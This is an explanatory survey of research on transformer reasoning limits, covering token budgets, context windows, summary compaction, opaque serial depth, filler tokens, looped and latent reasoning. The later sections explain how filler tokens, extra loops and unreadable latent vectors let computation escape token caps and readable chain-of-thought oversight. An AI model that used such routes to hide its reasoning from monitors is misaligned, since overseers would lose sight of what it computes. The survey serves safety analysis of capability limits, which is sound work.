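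But a model can use far more tokens than it needs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used more than 8,000 reasoning tokens on the largest matching problems. GPT-5.2 solved nearly all problems of that size with its internal reasoning off and instructions to write exactly 200 words. Limits of 50 and 100 words lowered its accuracy, at least with the prompts tested.

### Composing functions in a fixed number of layers

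*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) showed that a single layer can't reliably compose two functions with large enough domains. For repeated composition, a one-layer model needs a chain of thought that grows at least with the square root of the problem's size. Later that year, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a bound for multi-layer transformers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), without simplifying attention or assuming an unproven conjecture.

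Chen and colleagues extended the result on composition to any fixed number of layers. In their task, the prompt contains $L$ functions, each written out as a table. The model looks up a value in one table, uses the result to decide where to look in the next, and continues to the last. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the positions that hold a table can't see which entry the model will need from it. A model with $L$ layers fails at this task whenever

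$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $d$ is the length of the vector each head works with, $p$ is the number of bits per stored number and $n$ is the prompt length. A small model with one more layer can succeed, and so can a one-layer model that writes down $L$ intermediate results.

To find the prompt length at which a given model must fail, turn the formula round:

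$$n \geq (Hdp)^{2^{4L}}.$$

Suppose a model has 64 heads of length 128 and stores numbers in 16 bits, so that $Hdp = 131{,}072$. With a single layer, the exponent is 16 and the theorem applies from about $10^{82}$ tokens, which is more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. With two layers, it applies from about $10^{1310}$ tokens. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did the calculation for real models. The smallest prompt length, for a Qwen model with 28 layers, was about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

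For prompts of a million tokens, the one-layer version of the theorem applies only to models whose $Hdp$ is at most 2. The theorem proves that a chain can replace missing layers, but it doesn't give a length at which a real model would fail. It also doesn't show that any task needs a long chain, because $L$ written steps are enough for $L$ functions.

### One long chain against many short ones

A user who can't get a long chain of thought might run many short ones and take the most common answer. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues studied when this works in *Let Me Think!* (2025). They gave the model a network in two separate pieces and asked which of two targets, A or B, was connected to a starting point, so guessing succeeds half the time.

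One chain of polynomial length can solve this by searching the network. If TC0 does not contain every problem in L, a majority vote over any polynomial number of constant-length chains does hardly better than guessing, because the short chains run in parallel and, together with the vote, still amount to a constant-depth circuit.

For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that a model explores a network by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time, and that the number of lookups is proportional to the chain's length. When the two pieces are simple paths of length $\ell$, the model can always find the answer with $\ell - 1$ lookups. With $(\ell-2)/2$ lookups or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, and taking a vote among a billion such chains does not improve its accuracy.

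In a harder example, each piece is a series of $d$ junctions. A short route of length $l$ and a long one of length $2l$ connect each junction to the next, and the model can't tell them apart until it has followed them. For 500 junctions, the paper's formulas show that a search with $2.4ld$ lookups succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. With half as many lookups, which is still more than the shortest path requires, the probability of a correct answer is at most 50% plus about 3 in 10 million. A majority vote would need roughly 500 billion of these shorter searches to be right two-thirds of the time. Software that could recognise a completed path would still need more than a million attempts.

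This calculation relies on the assumption about lookups, which Mirtaheri and colleagues justify only informally, but their experiments show the same tendency. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, there was a range of chain lengths in which a slightly shorter chain needed many more votes to reach the same accuracy.

A per-call cap and a total cap can block different tasks. Suppose a search needs 100,000 tokens in one chain. A cap of 50,000 tokens per call could block it even if the user made a million independent calls, while a total cap of 200,000 tokens with no per-call limit would allow it. A scaffold can get around the per-call cap by joining the calls into one long chain.

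### Does a fixed cost per token rule out harder tasks?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) estimate that a forward pass takes about $N^2 d$ operations for a prompt of $N$ tokens and a model of width $d$, whatever the question. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems require more steps than that. Sikka and Sikka conclude that when a prompt contains such a problem, a language model can't carry out the computation and can only be right by accident.

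Their examples are listing every string of a certain length, multiplying large matrices, and agents' tasks such as confirming that a route through $n$ cities is the shortest. They use the last to argue that one agent often can't check another's work. They doubt that reasoning models overcome the problem, though they present this as an intuition, because each reasoning step is still limited to the same amount of computation and token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. They accept that several models working together can do more, and mention systems that combine models with other software as a possible remedy.

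The main objection is that a model can run many passes. On the programming forum Lobsters, the user hwayne compared the argument to claiming that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when a Llama model with roughly 3 billion parameters read any 17-token prompt. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning would add more than 60 trillion operations. With a chain of thought whose length is polynomial in the size of the input, a suitable transformer can solve every problem in P, including matrix multiplication.

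Two of the examples also have other problems. Two $n \times n$ matrices take up at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which is more than the $n^3$ steps of the simple multiplication method. A single pass therefore has enough operations to multiply them, though it may still fail for other reasons. For the shortest route through 20 cities, Sikka and Sikka count about $10^{17}$ candidate routes. A textbook method that builds up the best partial routes takes about 400 million steps, and they get the larger number only because they rule out such shortcuts. Hwayne also objected that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. That is true of many tasks, but nobody knows an easy way to check that a route is the shortest.

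The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks. With 20 disks that is 1,048,575 moves, so a model with a cap of a million tokens can't write them all out, but it can write a program of a few lines that prints them.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how much such programs help by giving twelve models puzzles that require a series of moves from one arrangement to another. The models solved 17–42% by reasoning in text and 76–94% when they could use tools. In text, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves but 34% of those that needed 30. At a constant error rate per move, it would have solved about 47% of the longer ones, so errors seem to become more frequent as the chain grows.

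Guo and colleagues attribute this to a limit in the architecture, partly because further training on ideal solutions improved accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. But they also calculate that attention can carry far more information than the puzzles require. Their results show that these models were unreliable over long chains, but don't rule out a transformer that does better.

### What a lower bound gives a safety argument

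If developers knew a lower bound on the reasoning tokens a dangerous task needs, they could set the cap below it and would not have to worry that testers had missed something. But no such bound is known for the tasks that worry people most, such as finding a serious flaw in widely used software.

The known lower bounds on reasoning tokens are also too small to rule out much. If a task needs one token of reasoning per token of input, a cap of 100,000 reasoning tokens excludes it only for inputs longer than 100,000 tokens. The tasks with known bounds are ones like counting bits, which an ordinary program does instantly.

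No minimum number of reasoning tokens can hold for a single fixed problem. If a 500-token input exploits a flaw in a particular program, some setting of a model's weights stores that input and outputs it without any reasoning. A useful bound would have to cover a class of problems, such as finding flaws in any program up to a certain length. Even then, it would probably concern only the worst case for each input length, as the bounds of Amiri and colleagues do.

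Typical cases of a task can be much easier than the worst case. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models twelve tasks on lists of 10 to 100 numbers, and found almost no relation between how many tokens the models used and how hard the tasks are in the worst case. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.21, where 1 would mean that both measures put the tasks in the same order. With lists of 80 numbers, a Nemotron model with 253 billion parameters needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum, which asks for numbers in the list that add up to a given target. Sorting is easy for a computer, but no known method solves every case of subset sum in polynomial time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model could often solve subset sum by reasoning about a small part of the list, whereas sorting requires a long answer with many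 chances to make a mistake. A token cap based on the worst-case difficulty of subset sum would have been far too high to stop this model from solving most of these lists.

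## What a context window limits, and what summaries and outside storage restore

The context window is a language model's working memory. Each forward pass starts from the tokens in the window, so the model can use an earlier result only if that result is still in the window. The window therefore limits how much information the model can keep available as it works, whereas a token budget limits how many steps it can take.

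### The window as memory

If a model always writes its most likely next token, the text in its window determines the text in the window at the next step. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $W$ tokens, there are about $V^W$ possible texts. The model on its own is therefore a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states, as Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. If it runs for more than $V^W$ steps, some text must recur, and the model then repeats itself forever.

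A model that chooses tokens at random still has on the order of $V^W$ states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

In theory this is a strict limit, because a finite-state machine can't check whether brackets match if they may be nested to any depth. The same limit applies to a laptop, which is also a finite-state machine. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 1 million tokens, the number of states is $(10^5)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$, far too many for the limit to rule out any practical task.

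It is more useful to ask how much information the window holds:

$$W \log_2 V \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \times 16.6 \approx 17 \text{ million bits},$$

or about 2 megabytes. Ordinary prose uses less of this, because only a small part of the vocabulary can sensibly follow any given text, as *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) notes. If 100 tokens could, each token would carry 6.6 bits and the window would hold about 0.8 megabytes.

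A two-megabyte context window is a limit for some tasks. For example, a model that receives 3 megabytes of random data piece by piece, with nowhere else to store it, can't reproduce all of it afterwards.

### Reusing the space

Normally a chain of thought stays in the window until the answer is complete, so every step uses up some memory. The window therefore limits running time as well. By Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound, a window of $S$ tokens allows at most about $S^2$ steps. Many problems need far more time than memory. For example, a program that tries every setting of 50 on/off switches has to store only the current setting, which takes 50 bits, but it goes through about $10^{15}$ settings.

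In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) studied a sliding window, where each new token pushes out the oldest. They proved that if the chain of thought can be as long as necessary, a transformer of fixed size with a window of $s$ tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to $s$. The window works as a queue that holds the machine's tape. The model reads the oldest token before it drops out and writes it back at the other end, changing it if the machine's rules require that. To move the head left, the model may have to copy the whole tape, so a single step of the machine can take about a million tokens if the tape has a million cells.

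Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, later reduced the number of tokens needed to simulate each step of a machine with $s$ tape cells to about $s^c$, where $c$ can be arbitrarily small given enough heads and layers. With $c = 0.1$, a step on a million-cell tape would take about four tokens, ignoring constant factors.

A model can also mark its own work for deletion. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to put one marker before their work on a subproblem, another between the work and its answer, and a third after the answer. When the third marker appears, the software deletes the work and keeps the answer. Subproblems can be nested.

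Yang and colleagues proved that, with this method, a computation of $T$ steps that uses $S$ memory cells needs only $T$ tokens and a window of $S$ tokens, up to constant factors. Summarising too often would waste time, so the model in their proof condenses its text only when it is more than twice as long as the summary would be. With a window of polynomial size, the method can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, while an ordinary chain that has to fit in such a window can solve only those in P. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be larger than P, but no one has proved it.

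In an experiment on Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses reveal who owns a fish, erasing cut the longest text from 151,192 tokens to 3,335. A model with 25 million parameters solved 97% of the puzzles with erasing and 25% without it, while guessing would solve 20%. The models had trained on the steps of a hand-written algorithm, so the experiment tested whether they could follow a long procedure within a short context, not whether they could find one themselves.

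In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) have a model pause at each subproblem while a new copy of it solves the subproblem in a fresh context window. The paused text stays in outside storage, and only the answer comes back. They trained three identical small transformers to reproduce searches from Go on a 4×4 board. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model got 38.5% entirely right, compared with 5.6% for the model using PENCIL's erasing and 1.0% for the one using an ordinary chain of thought.

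*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats all such methods as different rules for choosing which part of the accumulated text a model sees. The table shows how much the rule matters in theory, for a window of $S$ tokens that can at least hold the input.

| What happens to earlier text | Problems the model can solve | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in the window | All that take about $S$ steps, and none that take much more than $S^2$ | Merrill and Sabharwal |
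| The oldest token drops out | Exactly those that need memory proportional to $S$ | Li and Wang |
| The model replaces it with a result or summary | All that need memory proportional to $S$ | Yang and colleagues, for PENCIL |
| It waits outside while a fresh context solves a subproblem, to any depth | All that take time exponential in $S$ | Yang and colleagues, for recursion |

Yang, Srebro and Li also proved that no method confined to a single context can do better than summarising. Their recursive construction is more powerful because it uses outside storage, but it may need exponentially many paused contexts, more than any real token budget would allow.

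### Storage outside the window

In these theorems the window grows with the input, but a deployed model's window is fixed. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, asked what one fixed model can compute on inputs of any length. If the scaffold only summarises, the system has constant memory. If it keeps a long text outside the model, moves the window along it and adds each new token at the end, the system has memory proportional to the input's length. More elaborate scaffolds can make the system Turing complete.

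Schuurmans had already built a Turing-complete system from Google's Flan-U-PaLM without changing the model's weights. The scaffold around the model includes a dictionary that stores values under names. In each cycle, the scaffold takes the current prompt from the dictionary, fills in stored values, sends the result to the model and saves any assignments in the reply, including which prompt comes next. The code that does this is a finite-state machine, so it can't account for the system's Turing-completeness.

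Schuurmans wrote 15 prompts, one for each state of a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The tape uses two symbols, and one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so the model has only 29 cases to handle. Schuurmans tested all 29 with randomness turned off, and the model replied correctly each time. A computation made of these steps is correct if every step is correct.

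Here the model only chooses between two options according to whether a symbol is 0 or 1. Even so, some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) obtains universality from text generation alone, without a separate memory.

A universal system can also be very slow. If each step of the Turing machine used 1,000 tokens, 100 million tokens would be enough for 100,000 steps, which a laptop could run in about a millisecond. And as Cui and colleagues note, a system whose scaffold can run Python programs is Turing complete whatever model it uses, so universality doesn't distinguish a capable agent from a useless one.

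*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies outside storage to practical work on long inputs. The method keeps the user's prompt as a variable in a programming environment and shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few lines. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces, calls a model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and stores the replies in further variables. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one call.

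In one test, GPT-5 had to answer questions about 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, far too many to process directly in its window of 272,000. An agent that summarised the documents as it went got 70.5% right, and the recursive method got 91.3%. An ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file got 94.0%, so the main benefit here came from keeping the text outside the window.

Another test had an input of only 32,000 tokens, but the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries in it. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 both on its own and with compaction, and 58.0 with recursive calls. A larger window would not have helped, because the whole input already fit. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, gained less. It scored 23.1 with recursive calls and slightly lower when those calls could make further recursive calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to errors in the model's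 code.

### What a summary must lose

Many agents rely on context compaction, as do some tests of agents at large token budgets. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a summary of limited size can preserve. They model compaction as a game against an adversary, who chooses a collection of items, such as file names and error messages. In the selection game, the player keeps some of the items, up to a total size of $B$ bits. In the generation game, the player may write any message of up to $B$ bits, as a model does when it writes a summary. The player sees a question only after this step and must answer it from the kept items or the message.

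The generation game is equivalent to a standard problem in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has some data, and Bob has a question about it. Without knowing the question, Alice sends Bob a single message, which he uses to answer. The model that writes the summary corresponds to Alice, and the model that later reads it corresponds to Bob. The shortest summary that achieves a given error rate is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message that does, so decades of results about messages apply to summaries.

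Selection can need more space than free writing. Suppose the items come from a known list of 1,024 names, each 10 bits long, and the question is which names are present. A freely written message can use one bit per name, or 1,024 bits in all. A selector that must never be wrong needs room for all the names, which is 10,240 bits. For a list of $n$ names, the message needs $n$ bits and the selector needs $n \log_2 n$.

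No method of writing can get round the limit on information. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times and later has to recall one particular toss. Suppose its summary has one bit for every ten tosses. Information theory gives the lowest possible error rate $p$ as the solution below one half of

$$1 - H(p) = 0.1, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

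This comes to about 0.32, so even a perfect summary lets the agent recall a randomly chosen toss only 68% of the time.

Suppose an agent lists the software packages that a program uses and must later say, without error, whether any given package is among them. Its summary must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole list, so it can hardly be shorter than the list. If the summariser can predict which questions will come up, it can keep the information needed to answer them and lose less that matters.

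Tirmazi and colleagues tested a compaction service that Anthropic offers its customers. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and told it they would later ask only whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model answered 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list. In three runs it was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list still in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time.

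The summaries described the list only in general terms, in about 14,000 bits. A Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set compactly but sometimes reports an item that isn't in it, would have been wrong about a third of the time at that size. By the same formula, a filter of about 100,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, would have matched the 2% error. So the service lost much more information than it had to, though the model might need a tool to read such a filter. The test covers only one service and a task poorly suited to prose summaries.

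All these limits apply when the agent can't go back to the original text. Belcak and colleagues point out that the coin-toss problem disappears if the scaffold keeps a full record and lets the model look things up in it. Many agents store the record but continue from the summary alone. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing an 800,000-token history again to answer a single question would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5. Searching the record is much cheaper, but the agent has to recognise that there is something to search for.

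### The usable window

Models also make mistakes about text that is still in the window, so they often can't use the full advertised length well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, and all of them were less accurate with 128,000 tokens of context than with 32,000. Most also made up more answers about things the documents never mention. The rate of made-up answers rose from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air.

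The decline can begin much earlier. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a model called Jev fell from 93.5% accuracy on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000, although the longer examples may also have been harder in other ways. All three models in that study used evidence in the middle of the context least. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models usually checked facts less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even though the input always contained the necessary evidence. Two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

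How much context a model can use depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 could pick out one phrase from a very long text, but its accuracy fell at shorter lengths when the answer depended on every line, and at still shorter lengths when it depended on every pair of lines. Newer models show the same pattern. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card on GraphWalks, a test in which the prompt describes a large network. With 1 million tokens of context, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the points that link directly to a given point. At tracing a search outwards through the network, its score fell from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with 1 million, and the older Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 85.9 to 68.1.

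Models use long contexts less well than short ones, so a much smaller window may reduce an agent's performance only slightly. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six agent benchmarks with limits of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens per context, and had the models summarise their work whenever they neared the limit. Scores ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history. On seven benchmarks with long inputs, the models read files piece by piece instead of all at once, and their scores changed by between −0.4 and +40 points.

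In a stricter version, the agent took only one action per context and then passed on a written description of the state of its work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% this way and 70.0% with its full history. GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4% and 84.4% respectively. On a typical problem, no context was longer than about 8,000 tokens. Coding agents have an advantage because the files they edit preserve much of their earlier work. A 16,000-token cap on the window would therefore have limited these agents little, as long as they could summarise their work and keep files.

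## Computation that a token limit does not count

An 80-layer model runs through 80 million layers in sequence to write a million tokens, and a 160-layer model runs through twice as many. A token limit therefore bounds serial computation only if the amount of serial computation per token is known. Developers can increase that amount in several ways, some of which let the model do long stretches of work without writing anything that the limit counts.

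### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs because "layer" has no fixed meaning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a more exact measure. The paper treats a model as a circuit in which each gate does one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to a single number. Some points in the circuit hold content that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point.

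Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one whose size is polynomial in the model's parameter count. Without the limit on size, a huge lookup table would make any model count as shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds, each giving the depth of one circuit that computes the model's function.

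Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a network of one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The last step in each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the function, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
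- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Adding $n$ numbers takes only about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so making a layer wider adds little depth.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, the bound is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. Only ten of the layers attend to the whole context. Each of these adds up values over all $T$ tokens twice, which accounts for the 20. At the full length of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662, just 3% more than the part that doesn't depend on context. Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, has a bound of 4,490.

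If the 27B model writes a chain of 1,000 tokens, it makes 1,000 passes in sequence, which allows up to about 11.7 million dependent operations. Its opaque serial depth is still 11,662, because a readable token separates each pass from the next. If the model passed unreadable vectors between steps instead, its opaque depth would also be about 11.7 million. Opaque depth was designed for oversight, to measure how much a model can work out without showing it. The relevant measure for a limit on capability is the number of passes multiplied by the depth of each.

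A design's depth is hard to guess without calculating it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that does this. It gave 4,096 for a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only part of the network, and 11,268 for the 48-layer Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixtures of experts probably have lower depth. But when Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the program on newer models in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, it gave 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the dense Gemma 4 31B.

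### A revised definition

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published a version with different rules in September 2026. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values and cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can then do several small operations at once, which lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954, although the model hasn't changed. A depth figure therefore means little unless it is compared with another calculated under the same rules. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

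They also define which steps count as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left largely to judgement. For a step to count, the model must first have learned to produce human-understandable material there and must still be choosing from the same set of tokens. Developers must not have changed it to treat those tokens as a code for another kind of data. Ordinary later training doesn't change which steps count, even if it makes the chain hard to follow. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee a legible chain.

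For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens, the revised depth is roughly

$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right),$$

where the brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. With 80 layers, a width of 10,000 and a million tokens of context, this gives $80 \times (56 + 20 + 17) = 7{,}440$. With a thousand tokens of context it gives 6,640.

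Among open-weight models that use a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth (the amount of serial computation behind a token) above 17,000. Depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of active parameter count. If that continues and training compute keeps growing at its historical rate, depth in ordinary transformers will double only every three or four years.

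More depth also doesn't always mean more ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long normalisation procedure that has no learned parameters and acts on just 16 numbers. These procedures add 12,200 to the depth of the path through them. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, since such a procedure can't do any reasoning.

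### Filler tokens

A cap on output tokens doesn't apply to filler tokens in the prompt, such as a row of dots. The model processes these tokens in parallel, so they allow more computation but add almost no serial steps.

To decide whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero, a model can use $n^3$ filler tokens, one for each triple. At each filler position, the model retrieves the three numbers and checks their sum, and a later layer looks for any position where the check succeeded. The number of layers is the same for every $n$, but 100 numbers require a million filler tokens.

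Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, generalised this idea by proving that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof assumes averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied fixed precision and gave the first proof that filler tokens increase what a transformer can compute. In their setting, filler tokens extend this from only part of AC0 to all of it. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* later showed that precision and depth determine what padded transformers can compute, while several other design choices make no difference.

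Filler tokens can't replace a chain of thought on serial tasks. If the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of filler tokens lets a model with a fixed number of layers track five objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

### More layers

Extra layers do help with that task. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed transformers that recognise any regular language by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs. For inputs of up to $n$ tokens, they need

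$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 tokens and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

A similar result holds for graph reachability, but the construction needs $n^3$ filler tokens for a graph of $n$ points. A context window of a million tokens therefore limits it to about 100 points, although 80 layers would be enough for about 2.1 billion.

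Trained models come fairly close to the formula for regular languages. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects without a chain of thought, and measured how far into a sequence each model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model increased the length by only about seven tokens. If the trend held, an 80-layer model, far deeper than any they tested, could learn to track about a million rearrangements in one pass.

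Tasks without a known shortcut, such as repeated squaring, benefit much less from extra layers. With known methods, doubling the layers would only roughly double the number of squarings a model could do per token.

### Running the same layers again

A developer can also increase depth without adding parameters. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192 in total.

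Looping saves memory, because the model stores each set of weights only once, but it doesn't save computation. Nanbeige's two passes take about as much computation as 44 separate layers would. The rule of two operations per parameter per token therefore gives too low an estimate for these models unless each looped parameter is counted once per pass.

Some models let the operator choose the number of loops after training. Raschka describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 with two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end. The middle four can run 8, 32 or 64 times, so a token passes through 36 layers at 8 loops and 260 at 64. The same token cap allows about seven times as much serial computation at 64 loops as at 8.

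The practical gains so far look modest. The 3.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving on a test of common sense after about eight loops, though more loops still helped on mathematics and programming. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass didn't justify the extra computation. Another study that Raschka describes compared looped and ordinary models with the same computation per token, and estimated that the looped ones needed 7–18% less training compute to predict equally well.

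In theory, loops can do much more if their number grows with the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal show that about $\log n$ loops let a single set of weights track five objects through any number of swaps. With filler tokens as well, a model with $(\log n)^d$ loops can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, which are those solvable by polynomial-size circuits with majority gates whose depth grows like $(\log n)^d$. Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve in parallel in time that grows like a power of $\log n$. If NC differs from P, as most researchers expect, some problems in P need more loops than any fixed power of $\log n$.

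With more loops, a model may not need a chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) cites a proof that a looped transformer can do whatever a chain can with the same number of iterations, as long as the chain involves no random choices. A cap on tokens would then have to come with a cap on loops to limit what the model can do.

### Latent thoughts

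Loops end when the model writes a token. In a method called Coconut, the model can run for many steps without writing a token, because it feeds its final vector back in as the next input. These steps are often called latent thoughts. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits from one pass to the next, while a vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold 160,000 bits.

Each latent step is a full forward pass, but a limit on tokens alone does not include it. If the vectors aren't readable, 1,000 latent steps multiply opaque serial depth by 1,000 under either definition.

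Xu and Sato compared latent steps with chain tokens by treating a task as a network of small calculations. A chain writes one result per token, so its length grows with the number of calculations. A latent step can do every calculation whose inputs are ready, so the number of steps depends only on the longest series of dependent calculations. To add 1,000 numbers, a chain that records each partial sum writes 999 of them, while a latent model could finish in ten steps. However, the latent model's vectors must be large enough to hold many results at once, and the proof allows a different model for each input length.

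They also proved that $(\log n)^k$ latent steps give exactly TC$^k$, while a chain of $(\log n)^k$ tokens stays within TC$^{k-1}$. The limit on the chain comes from applying the earlier argument about logarithmic chains to each block of $\log n$ tokens in turn.

To test this, Xu and Sato trained small looped transformers and small models with chains on four tasks. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

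| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 chain tokens | 64 chain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Graph reachability | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models usually needed far fewer iterations, but they didn't necessarily use less computation, because each loop processes the whole sequence again, while a chain token adds only one position.

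Xu and Sato also describe an advantage of chains of thought over latent steps. A model draws its chain tokens at random, so it can run randomised methods, for example to estimate how many solutions a puzzle has. Latent steps involve no random choices. The proof of this advantage assumes that some counting problems have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. That assumption is doubtful, because most complexity theorists expect that efficient randomised methods can be replaced by efficient deterministic ones.

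### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion models also don't tie the number of passes to the number of tokens. They start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise the whole block over several rounds. Svete and Sabharwal proved in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) that such models are equivalent, at fixed precision, to looped transformers with filler tokens. A constant number of rounds keeps them inside AC0, while about $\log n$ rounds are enough for any regular language. They can also simulate a chain of thought, with some overhead.

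These results assume that the model chooses which positions to fill and can revise them later. Choosing the positions lets it do the easy parts of a problem first. If it had to fill positions in random order and predict every one perfectly, it could compute no more than a single pass can.

Google's DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time in at most 48 passes, and usually stops after 12 to 16. Each pass processes all 256 positions, so the model may do up to 48 times as much work per token as a model that writes one token per pass. But it makes at most 48 passes in sequence, while the other model would make 256.

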